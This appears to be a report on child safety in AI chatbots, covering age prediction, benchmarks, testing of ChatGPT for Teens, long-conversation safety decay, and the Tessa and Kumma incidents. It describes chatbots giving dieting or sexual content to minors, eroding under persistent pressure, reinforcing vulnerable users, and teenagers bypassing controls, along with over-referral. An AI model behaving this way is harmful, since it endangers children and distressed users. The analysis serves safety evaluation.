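Surveys can reach people whom the developer has excluded from its logs or mistaken for adults. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children and technology, found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds in the United States had used AI chatbots. The figure was 58% at ages 9 to 12, 71% at 13 to 15 and 77% at 16 to 17. Of all the children surveyed, 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they used most often.

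The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children online between 18 and 26 March 2026, in English or Spanish, with a margin of error of 3.8 percentage points for the whole sample. SSRS first described AI as a kind of computer program that learns from a lot of information, and gave examples including chatbots, image generators and the summaries at the top of search results. It then asked, "How often, if ever, do you use or interact with any type of AI?" Under that broad definition, 86% said they used AI, most commonly search summaries. Headlines about "children using AI" may therefore count children who have only read a summary on a Google results page.

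SSRS invited the children through parents on its survey panel, and a parent had to consent. Children who use chatbots in secret may be reluctant to admit it in such a survey, so the 67% may be too low, though the survey can't show by how much. Among children who said a chatbot had shown them something unsuitable, 53% had told no trusted adult. *Teens are turning to AI chatbots for emotional support* (Moore, Kelly and Dvir, 2026) cites another study in which 63% of the teenagers and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one.

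Survey results vary considerably with the wording of the question and the time span it covers. In the March survey, 37% of the children who used AI, or about 32% of all children, had at some point discussed feelings or personal problems with it. Moore and colleagues cite a range of 13% to 20% for teenagers who sought support from AI for emotional concerns over two months in 2025. These figures are compatible because the first covers any time in the past and the second covers only two months.

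The March results imply that about 81% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 86% of 16- to 17-year-olds had used AI for schoolwork at least once, but Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports 70% for teenagers from a survey published in August. Use is unlikely to have fallen that much within months, so the difference probably comes from the questions or the sample. To detect drift with surveys, a developer has to ask the same question of the same kind of sample each time.

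A survey of minors is also not enough to fill in the register, because it estimates what share of children use chatbots, not what share of a product's users are children. To convert one to the other, the developer would need the number of children in every country it serves, how many of them use its product each month, and its total number of users. The survey does show that enough minors use chatbots for the developer of a popular one to expect them among its users, including children younger than the 13-to-17 range for which OpenAI designed its teen settings.

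### How age prediction works

A survey can't say which accounts belong to minors, and safeguards that depend on age need to know exactly that. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) sets out a plan to predict whether each user is over or under 18 and to send the younger ones automatically to a more protected version of ChatGPT. The company announced the automatic under-18 experience in January 2026. The process runs roughly as follows:

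1. A person opens an account and may state an age.
2. As the person uses the account, the system collects signals. OpenAI's signals, as listed in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, are how old the account is, when the person is active, how they use the product, what they talk about and what age they gave.
3. A machine learning model combines the signals into an estimate. Algebra questions at four in the afternoon suggest a pupil, though a teacher preparing a lesson may ask the same things.
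4. The developer decides how strong the evidence must be before the system treats the account as a minor's.
5. The system switches that account to the teen settings. ChatGPT's include a filter on sensitive content that the teenager can't turn off, reminders to take breaks, and a study mode that gives hints instead of answers. A parent who links an account can also set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.
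6. An adult whom the system has misjudged needs some way to prove their age and return to the ordinary settings.

The fourth step involves a trade-off, because the system will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. For example, a hypothetical service has 100 million accounts, 10% of which belong to minors. Its system detects 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults.

| Accounts | Flagged as minors | Not flagged | Total |
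|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 9 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| Adults | 4.5 million | 85.5 million | 90 million |
| All | 13.5 million | 86.5 million | 100 million |

The system misses 1 million of the 10 million minors, who keep the adult settings, and wrongly flags 4.5 million of the 90 million adults, who lose them. Although it judges 95% of adults correctly, a third of the flagged accounts belong to adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If the developer required less evidence to flag an account, the system might find 95% of the minors and wrongly flag 10% of the adults, which would leave 500,000 minors undetected and 9 million adults restricted. No setting removes both errors, so the developer has to decide how many restricted adults it will accept for each additional minor it finds.

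In the first version, minors make up about 1.2% of the accounts that keep the adult settings, down from 10%, but the minors who remain are unlikely to be typical. Teenagers who gave a false age, are active late at night and talk about adult subjects are the hardest to detect, and they may also be at greater risk. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute found that its test accounts registered as adults never switched to ChatGPT's teen settings, even after testers said they were 13.

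A developer might also want to use age prediction to fill in the register's figure for the share of minors. The share of flagged accounts won't do as it stands, since it is 13.5% in the example and the true share is 10%. If *F* is the flagged share, *r* the proportion of minors the system detects and *f* the proportion of adults it wrongly flags, the true share *s* follows from

F = r·s + f(1 − s)

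which gives

s = (F − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers above, this is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%.

The correction fails when minors are rare. Suppose that minors make up 1% of the office assistant's users, exactly its limit. The same system would flag 5.85% of the accounts, most of them adults'. The true false alarm rate is 5%, but if the developer believes it is 4%, the formula gives 2.2% minors and the owner raises an alarm needlessly. If the developer believes it is 6%, the result is slightly below zero, which is impossible. To monitor a limit of 1%, the developer would have to know the false alarm rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. It would also have to remeasure the rate regularly, because teenagers' habits change and a system trained on last year's users may misjudge this year's.

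### The dispute over mandatory age checks

Governments could instead require companies to check every user's age. Koh argues for this in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors* (2026), a news analysis in Singapore's *Straits Times*. In her view, teen safeguards can't reach all underage users while accounts are optional and nobody verifies the age people enter. Lim Sun Sun, a professor of communication and technology at Singapore Management University, told her that mandatory checks would make AI companies take more responsibility for young users. Koh adds that the rule would have to cover all chatbots, or users would move to the least restricted one.

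Since April 2026, Singapore has required app stores to stop users under 18 from downloading unsuitable apps, such as dating services. The stores can check age using identity documents, credit card details, face scans or analysis of how people use the service. Chatbot companies' policies vary. Anthropic requires an account and disables those it judges to belong to minors, Google lets people use Gemini without an account, and Character.AI has banned open-ended chats for under-18s since 2025.

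In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes age checks for all users. Ambrose considers age verification an ineffective policy that legislators are copying from social media regulation. Ambrose also objects that it inconveniences adults and forces companies to collect personal information they might not otherwise hold.

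In the invented service, age prediction left one million minors with adult settings. If the company asks only flagged users for proof of age, it inconveniences 4.5 million adults before restoring their settings, and it misses all one million minors because the system never flagged them. To reach those minors, it has to check everybody, including 90 million adults. A teenager with a borrowed credit card may still get through, and Koh gives no figures for how many minors the existing checks stop. Age prediction also intrudes on privacy, because it analyses what people do and talk about, but most adults never have to hand over a document.

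Ambrose proposes a "child flag" instead. A parent would mark a device as a child's when setting it up, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Chatbot companies would then learn that a user is under age without collecting more data about anyone. The flag would produce few false alarms, but it is optional, so it would miss children whose parents never set it and children who borrow an unmarked device. The developer would therefore learn only the minimum number of minors using the model.

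Zhang Renwen of Nanyang Technological University, whom Koh also interviewed, argues that youth safety filters should be the default for all users because harmful conversations affect adults too. If nobody could switch the filters off, a developer's safety claim would no longer depend on detecting minors. But all 90 million adults in the example would then have the restrictions that age prediction imposes on 4.5 million, and the developer would still have to show that the filters protect children.

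## Testing whether safeguards work for minors and people in distress

A developer may know that teenagers or people in crisis use its product without knowing whether its refusals, filters and parental alerts work for them. The office assistant's developer guessed that there would be 20 harmful outcomes per million conversations, and it would have to test with minors to replace that guess with evidence. Such tests usually count bad answers, which are easier to observe than harm.

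### Setting up the test

The cheapest method is to send prompts to the model through its API and have another model grade the answers. Torney leads AI assessments at the Youth AI Safety Institute, the part of Common Sense Media that tests products, and warns in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* that this method may test a product no teenager has used. System prompts, filters, memory, age settings and parental controls are often missing when a tester calls the model directly.

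The institute tests through ordinary accounts instead. According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, staff set up accounts as children or teenagers where they can, keep the age protections on, and write to the chatbot as invented young people. Each persona needs enough detail to sustain a conversation. One persona in the institute's ChatGPT test is a 14-year-old girl whose mother has died, who lives with an abusive father and who has just found out that her boyfriend is cheating. The tester is given her backstory, some opening messages and instructions for how the girl's disclosures should deepen.

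Clinicians then decide what a good answer must contain, ideally before anyone has seen the chatbot's answers. For the ChatGPT test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists reviewed 390 mental health prompts and marked 201 as warranting a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a professional. Testers also need the unmarked prompts to check for unnecessary referrals, which teenagers may stop reading if they keep seeing them. Without those prompts, a chatbot that added a hotline number to every message would get a perfect score. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of the 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which the psychiatrists had marked.

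Testers need to set a pass mark in advance, or they will be tempted to decide that a result of, say, 88% is good enough. Common Sense Media currently requires a product to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures, because missing one can be fatal. Testers often repeat a prompt because the same model can answer it differently each time.

To test the office assistant, the developer could open accounts inside a customer's workspace for personas of sixteen-year-old apprentices, based on what customers report. One apprentice might ask for help hiding a mistake from a supervisor and mention, several messages later, that he hasn't slept for days.

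Torney concedes that a researcher with a test account still isn't a teenager. A full assessment can also take weeks, so the product may have changed by the time the results appear.

### Child-safety benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring rule. It is much faster to run than an assessment with human testers, so a developer can repeat it for every new version. *MinorBench* (2025) tested six models on requests unsuitable for children. Without child-safety instructions, most of the models refused fewer than 10% of the requests. Adding such instructions to the system prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate from 4.3% to 97.0%. Newer models have replaced those six, so the figures are out of date, but they show how much a model's behavior can depend on its system prompt, even when its weights stay the same.

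In *Safe-Child-LLM*, Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2025) assembled 200 adversarial prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and graded refusals from 0 to 5. They took the prompts from existing red-teaming collections, which later researchers criticised for focusing on adults. The results cover only models from 2025 or earlier.

A model can adapt to a child only if something indicates that the user is a child. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) measured this in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, using questions typical of children aged 7 to 11. Scores rose by 8.6% to 46.8% when the wording suggested a child, and by a further 9.9% to 30.4% when the researchers stated the age. A child who writes like an adult and has given a false birth year would get the least suitable answers.

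*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on 500 prompts in twelve risk categories. In four categories, the user is a child, for example one who treats the chatbot as a therapist. In the other eight, the user wants help exploiting a child, for example by impersonating a trusted adult. A clinical psychologist and a panel of 30 parents labelled answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and the researchers used those labels to calibrate three AI judges.

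Overall failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 did clearly better than GPT-5.4. But these rates average over very different situations. Claude Fable 5 almost never helped a would-be abuser in several of those categories, yet it failed 26% of the prompts in which a child used it in place of a therapist and 17% of those on emotional dependency. GPT-5.5 failed 44% on emotional dependency. For a developer worried about lonely teenagers, the relevant figures are the rates for those categories, not the overall rate.

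The scoring has weaknesses too. The judges agreed with parents only moderately, about as well as parents agreed with each other. Claude Opus 4.6 carries 70% of the weight in the judges' combined score, so the score may be biased towards other Claude models. When the researchers tested a dummy model that answered every prompt with "Sorry, I cannot help with that request," the judges accepted 99.9% of its answers. That reply is fine for a would-be abuser, but it would give a suicidal child no help and would fail the institute's test for crisis referrals.

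Other benchmarks cover more products and languages. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* that the average model failed nearly half of the scenarios in the KORA benchmark. KORA also describes a version for finished apps, which runs 104 conversations through each app's real interface and compares the features of minors' and adults' accounts. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) tests 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and warns that its scores don't establish that a model is suitable for unsupervised use by adolescents.

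### ChatGPT before and after its teen mode

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of prompts, filters and interface features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT with teen accounts from 13 July to 17 August and ran the same prompts again from 25 August to 28 September. The two rounds used more than 4,000 prompts in all. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

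Several safeguards worked. ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in both rounds, and it generally did not give out self-harm methods or restrictive eating plans. The clinicians thought much of what it wrote in crisis conversations was sound, and sometimes better than before the launch. In one conversation, it recognised near-fainting and a fluttering heartbeat after purging as signs of danger and said the teenager should tell her mother and see a paediatrician.

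Referrals were much weaker. The table gives results for the 201 prompts the psychiatrists had marked, sent from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

| Share of answers that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
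| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT made 74% of the warranted referrals, down from 77%. The drop amounts to about six answers out of 201, which ordinary variation between runs might explain. But both figures are far below the 95% pass mark, so ChatGPT failed whether or not teen mode made things worse.

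The change in how often answers named a hotline also varied widely by topic. The share fell from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. Before the launch, almost every answer to the marked prompts included at least one follow-up question, often to check something such as whether the teenager felt faint at that moment. After the launch, only 13% did.

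Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new settings might not have caused the differences. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both rounds would have helped separate the two effects. A new model would probably have changed the adult accounts' answers too, and that change could be subtracted from the change in the teen accounts. The institute also didn't calculate how closely its reviewers agreed, and it tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area.

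### The dispute over parental alerts

An OpenAI executive told Engadget that employees review all flagged content before a linked parent gets an alert, and that the company aims to send the alert within an hour (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

To find out what triggers an alert, the institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account before starting a conversation. It used four personas: one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

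The institute did receive four alerts during its main tests, which ran for weeks. Before the launch, it sent 990 prompts from one account, 541 of which warranted a crisis resource, and received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, it sent 450 prompts from another account, 251 of which warranted a resource, and received two alerts within an hour of testing the topics they concerned. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a history of worrying conversations than on the severity of any one message.

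OpenAI objects that the testers didn't wait long enough. The company told the institute that alerts can arrive only after a parent's and a teenager's accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it has since added this to its help pages. It told Engadget that "the bulk of their testing" may have ended before the parental controls were active, and that a technical fault may also have delayed messages.

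The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* quotes a statement from its director, Tom Siegel, that several accounts past the activation period had still produced no alerts. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that, according to the institute, OpenAI had confirmed before the tests that the teen features were fully launched.

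The objection undermines the results from accounts linked for less than three hours, since they could not have produced an alert whatever the tester wrote. It also weakens the institute's explanation, because the accounts that produced alerts had both a long history of worrying conversations and weeks of use, and either could explain the difference. The accounts linked for longer are better evidence that alerts are unreliable, though there were only "several" of them. Eating-disorder alerts only became available on 10 September, so the date of the conversation also matters for two of the four personas. A cleaner test would link new accounts, wait a day, and then have testers disclose a crisis immediately on half of them and build up to it over weeks on the other half.

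Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links the accounts on the evening of a crisis will get no alerts for about the first three hours. A safety assessment that relies on these alerts should list "linked for at least three hours" among its conditions. The delay also doesn't explain the referrals missing from ChatGPT's own answers.

Parents and experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. In 26 interviews for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025), they reviewed real conversations between young people and AI companions. Parents regarded a single mention of suicide as high risk, while experts looked for patterns such as repeated references to self-harm. A system that followed the experts' approach could work as intended and still not alert parents who relied on it to a single mention of suicide.

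The institute gets money from philanthropy and industry, including makers of products it tests, and Engadget reports that the OpenAI Foundation is among its funders. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. Funding from the OpenAI Foundation would give the institute a reason to be lenient with OpenAI, so it doesn't explain the harsh rating.

### Teenagers on adult accounts

All these safeguards depend on the account being in teen mode, but the accounts the institute registered to 19-year-olds never switched to it, even when testers said they were 13. The institute had testers use the accounts as young teenagers would. Over seven days, the testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, during and after school hours, about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework.

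ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its answers, so a parent who read an answer might assume the protections were on. The test is too small to estimate what share of teenagers OpenAI's age prediction misses, and adults acting as teenagers may produce different signals than real teenagers do.

Teenagers can also get around some controls on correctly registered accounts. Parents can shut the app down during Quiet Hours, but this stops working if the teenager changes the device's time zone. During Study Hours, new chats start in study mode, but the teenager can delete the "@study" prefix from a message and get finished homework.

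### Longer conversations

Many safety tests consist of one prompt and one answer, but a distressed person may write for hours. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Common Sense Media had already found in an assessment of ChatGPT that AI becomes less safe as conversations get longer.

Length would matter even if the model stayed equally safe throughout. If each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful, independently of the others, the probability of at least one harmful answer among *n* is

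1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When *p* is 0.1%, the probability of at least one failure is 0.5% over five answers and 4.9% over fifty. If the model gets worse and *p* rises to 1% for the last 25 of the fifty, the probability reaches 24%. A test of only the first answer would give 0.1% whether or not the model gets worse later.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how risk develops in conversations with vulnerable users. They had a language model play people with one of five conditions, such as depression or psychosis, who wanted one of six things from the chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, which gave 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A second model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

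The ratings rose as conversations went on, most steeply for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Simulated healthy adults who asked for the same six things received significantly less concerning answers. The researchers attribute much of the risk to behaviour that is often helpful, such as validation, when it reinforces a particular user's condition. Such reinforcement would be hard to detect in a single reply. Agreeing once that a friend was unkind is harmless, but doing so over ten turns may help persuade someone with paranoia that everyone is against them.

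To check the automated ratings, clinicians rated 488 exchanges. The automated ratings correlated with theirs at 0.49, slightly better than the 0.41 between two clinicians, so clinicians' ratings are also an imprecise standard. Some of the increase comes from the study's design. The simulated user tried to provoke a failure and ended the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded, so failed conversations tended to end on a bad response. Newer versions have since replaced the chatbots tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and within the study newer versions generally did better than older ones.

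Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested conversations much longer than ten turns in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. They gave three open-weight models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate classifier labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

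For short conversations, the researchers generated two alternatives at every step and followed all of them, which gave 2,048 paths per run. For long conversations, they sampled 2,500 per model and request. The table shows the share of safe answers at the model's 1st, 6th and 51st replies, which are the 1st, 11th and 101st messages after the opening request.

| Model | Request | First reply | 6th reply | 51st reply |
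|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the loss came within the first six replies, so extending a one-answer test by a few replies would have revealed it. The model's answers kept getting worse even as the classifier rated more of the simulated user's later messages as safe, which is evidence against the explanation that the user simply became more forceful. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They add that the user may still be pursuing the harmful aim indirectly in messages the classifier rates as safe.

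These percentages don't apply directly to a teenager in distress on ChatGPT. The models are fairly small and ran without a product's filters, neither request concerned minors or a mental health crisis, and the user never gave up. Someone who mentions self-harm after three hours of homework tests the model differently. The researchers also relied on one classifier and left human review for later work.

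*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which based its simulations on documented cases of harm, found that 54.8% of harmful answers came in the first two stages of a crisis, when people express distress only indirectly. Safeguards seemed to respond only once the severity was explicit. Answers also got much worse in the most extreme stages. A developer therefore needs to test both short conversations with faint signs of distress and long ones that escalate.

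A developer can use its own logs to decide how long a test conversation should be. According to Engadget, OpenAI says that under 2% of teenage users spent more than three consecutive hours on ChatGPT. In the institute's tests, 150 messages took about an hour and a half, so the longest conversations in Salmani and Lewis's study would take roughly an hour. Three hours is much longer, and even 1% is a large group on a product with millions of teenage users.

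How the developer defines a single conversation also matters. Common Sense Media saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in single chats of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions in which testers spread close to 400 prompts over several chats. An assumption register could include the share of users whose total daily use is longer than the longest test.

### What lawsuits can show about cause

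Lawsuits describe conversations far longer than any of these tests, but courts may not yet have examined their claims. In 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. According to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, she alleges that a chatbot drew him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his suicide. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old made a similar allegation about ChatGPT in Raine v. OpenAI.

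More suits have followed. *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (Vaishnavi J, 2025) lists OpenAI, Replika and Character.AI among the companies facing claims over self-harm or sexualised contact with teenagers. OpenAI still faced multiple suits from families in October 2026, according to a CNN report relayed by Khaama Press in *ChatGPT for Teens Rated “Unacceptable Risk” by Watchdog*. A complaint gives one side's account, and a settlement ends a case without a finding on whether that account is true.

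Such cases are best read as medical case reports, which each describe a single patient. The chat records, if authentic, show what the chatbot wrote but can't establish what would have happened without it. OpenAI's estimates imply that about a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent while using ChatGPT, and some of them would come to harm even without the chatbot's influence. Someone whose condition is getting worse may also write to a chatbot more, so a long record could be a result of the crisis as well as a cause. Showing cause would require a comparison, such as one between similar users with and without a new safeguard.

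A case report can still reveal a situation that nobody has tested. Engadget describes a 29-year-old woman who took her own life in early 2025 and left nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Her mother says that neither her family nor her therapist knew how serious her condition was. Whatever part the chatbot played, parental alerts and teen settings would not have applied to her, and none of the tests described here used a conversation nearly that long.

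Character.AI now bars under-18s from open-ended chats, so it no longer has to show that its safeguards keep working over months of such conversation for the minors it identifies. It still has to show this for minors it doesn't identify, such as a fourteen-year-old who registers as an adult.

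## Tracking the products a model is built into

Teen settings and parental alerts protect people only inside the product that has them. When another company builds the same model into a toy or a homework app, that company sets up its own accounts, filters and age checks, or leaves them out. The model's developer can't tell whether its safety assessment still holds without finding out which products contain the model and what their makers have changed.

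Suppose the developer of the office assistant starts selling API access, and a publisher of training courses uses the model in a study app for apprentices. One condition in the assumption register was that no outside product would use the model, so this first contract breaks it. The developer still has to work out which of its safeguards the study app has kept.

### What the maker of a product can change

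A publisher using an ordinary API can't alter the model's weights, but it controls nearly everything around them. It writes the system prompt, which may give the model a persona, such as a cheerful study partner. It chooses the filters, the interface, the audience and the documents that the software looks up and adds to the prompt. It can also connect tools, which create their own risks.

When an app uses a model through the developer's API, the refusals trained into the model's weights remain, and any monitoring on the developer's servers still covers the app's requests. The app doesn't get the features the developer built into its own chat window, including the report button.

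| What the publisher changes | Safeguards that remain | What needs a new test |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Trained refusals, though they may weaken | Behaviour that depended on the old instructions |
| Persona | Trained refusals, though they may weaken | Whether the model drops the role when, for example, a user mentions suicide |
| Filters | Trained refusals and the developer's monitoring | Everything the old filters used to catch |
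| Retrieved documents | Trained refusals and filters on answers | Answers based on wrong, unsuitable or hostile documents |
| Interface | Trained refusals and filters on the developer's servers | Speech recognition, memory, long conversations, warnings |
| Audience | All of them | Whether they suit the new users |

The system prompt alone can greatly change which requests a model accepts. Going by the MinorBench results, if a toy maker left out child-safety instructions, GPT-4o-mini would accept about 96 of every 100 unsuitable requests, compared with 3 if the instructions were included.

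A downstream developer can also make a model safer, because it often knows who its users are. A toy maker can state the child's age in the system prompt of every conversation, whereas in a general chatbot the age has to be inferred. Stating it should bring the kind of improvement that Arif, Borah and Mihalcea measured. Newer models may respond more or less strongly to such instructions, so the developer has to measure the effect on the model it sells.

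Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the developer can't assume that even the trained refusals remain.

### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

Tessa was a chatbot that researchers designed to help prevent eating disorders. It dates from 2018, according to Gizmodo. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, paid for its development, and Cass, a mental health chatbot company, ran it for free.

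The version the researchers tested was a scripted program that could only choose among answers people had written in advance. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist who helped lead the team, said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) that they chose this design because they thought AI wasn't ready for people at risk of an eating disorder.

In 2022 Cass upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to compose new answers. Tessa kept its name and purpose, but the researchers' evidence came from a program that Cass no longer ran. This was a change to the system rather than context drift, but the effect on NEDA was much the same because, by its own account, it didn't know about the change.

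In March 2023 NEDA told its helpline volunteers that it would close the helpline, which had run for more than 20 years, and make more use of the chatbot Tessa. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa that May. It gave her targets for losing weight and restricting calories, advice that can contribute to an eating disorder. NEDA announced on 30 May that it had taken Tessa down, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent it screenshots. *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot* (Morris, 2023) pointed out that NEDA's plan for the helpline had by then been public for less than a week. A psychologist who tried Tessa before it went offline got similar advice. Gizmodo put the number of users at about 2,500, but outsiders could not tell how many had received such advice.

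NEDA and Cass gave different accounts of the upgrade. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. Both accounts could be true if the contract allowed upgrades in general and Cass didn't tell NEDA about this one.

In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder organisation had already reported that Tessa was telling her to avoid "unhealthy" foods. Rauws says this answer came from the script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it. Rauws also says the generative feature gave another answer outside NEDA's guidelines in early 2023, but Thompson told Michigan Public that she didn't know which incident he meant.

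A scripted chatbot is unusually easy to monitor because all its answers should come from an approved list. NEDA could have asked for a daily check of Tessa's answers against that list, with no unlisted answers allowed. The first generated answer would have revealed the upgrade. The check would also have settled the argument about October by showing whether the fault lay in the script or in a changed program.

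Tessa's audience was probably about to change as well. The researchers had built it for prevention, but people who turned to NEDA after the helpline closed might well have been more seriously ill. Thompson later said the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant Tessa to offer the kind of human connection the helpline did.

### Kumma, the talking bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought four AI toys for its annual report on toy safety. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes full tests of three, because the fourth couldn't stay connected to the internet. The testers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. Some exchanges were brief, and others lasted ten minutes to an hour.

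One of the toys was Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose another model on a web page. With GPT-4o, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes adding that a child should ask an adult. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to light a match.

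In short exchanges about sex or drugs, Kumma tended to give some information and then change the subject. In longer exchanges, when running on GPT-4o, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the testers hadn't mentioned, including role play between a teacher and a student.

The other two toys, a stuffed rocket called Grok from the company Curio (unrelated to xAI's model) and a small robot called Miko 3, refused most of the questions about dangerous objects. Miko 3 retained almost nothing from one request to the next, which made it a duller companion but also prevented testers from leading it gradually towards a forbidden topic.

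Miko 3's interface also caused a problem that no text-based test of the model would have found. The robot sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the short name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, and then chatted about the game with a user whose age the testers had set to five.

The tests show that Kumma's safeguards could fail badly, but not whether the main cause was GPT-4o, FoloToy's instructions or a missing filter. The testers couldn't find out exactly which models Curio and Miko used, and the toys answered the same question differently on different occasions. A controlled test would run the same conversations many times on GPT-4o alone, then with FoloToy's system prompt, and then with its filters as well. Murray and colleagues concede that a child would be unlikely to ask about sex in the way their testers did, so the results don't indicate how often children heard such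 answers.

Before PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, OpenAI referred the group to its usage policies, which require companies that build on its models to keep minors safe. OpenAI suspended FoloToy the day after publication. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that FoloToy had violated these policies and that OpenAI monitors and enforces them for every developer who uses its API (Michigan Public, 2025). The public accounts describe a suspension that followed PIRG's test and don't mention any earlier warning from OpenAI's own monitoring.

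FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, then halted sales of all its products and began a safety audit, the technology site Futurism reported. Its chief executive, Larry Wang, confirmed the withdrawal to CNN, whose report appears in CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). The toys soon went back on sale, according to Fox News' *Company restores AI teddy bear sales after safety scare*.

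When PIRG tested the bear again that December, the bear no longer gave instructions for lighting matches or discussed sexual fetishes. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports the retest and notes that nobody had disclosed the terms of OpenAI's suspension. PIRG explained that FoloToy had changed the toy after its audit (Combs, 2025). The retest is encouraging, but FoloToy knew from the first report which topics had caused the scandal. It could have blocked those and left the bear just as easy to steer onto other unsuitable topics.

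Other toys still had problems. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Miko 3, Grem and Bondu with accounts set to ages 6 to 13, and found in January that 27% of answers were unsuitable for children, despite the toys' guardrails. PIRG gave examples rather than a failure rate, so comparing the two tests can't show whether Miko 3 had become better or worse.

### Who can see what along the chain

When a child talks to a toy like Kumma, the maker's software turns the speech into text, adds a system prompt and sends both to a model. The request may go straight to the model's developer or through a reseller, such as a cloud company that offers many developers' models. The toy maker, the developer and any reseller each see a different part of how the model is being used.

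| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Parent or other user | What the product says in their presence | Which model is answering and with what instructions |
| Maker of the product | Its own prompts, filters, customers and conversations | How thoroughly the developer tested the model for this use |
| Reseller | Who pays and how much traffic they send | What the product is for, unless the maker declares it |
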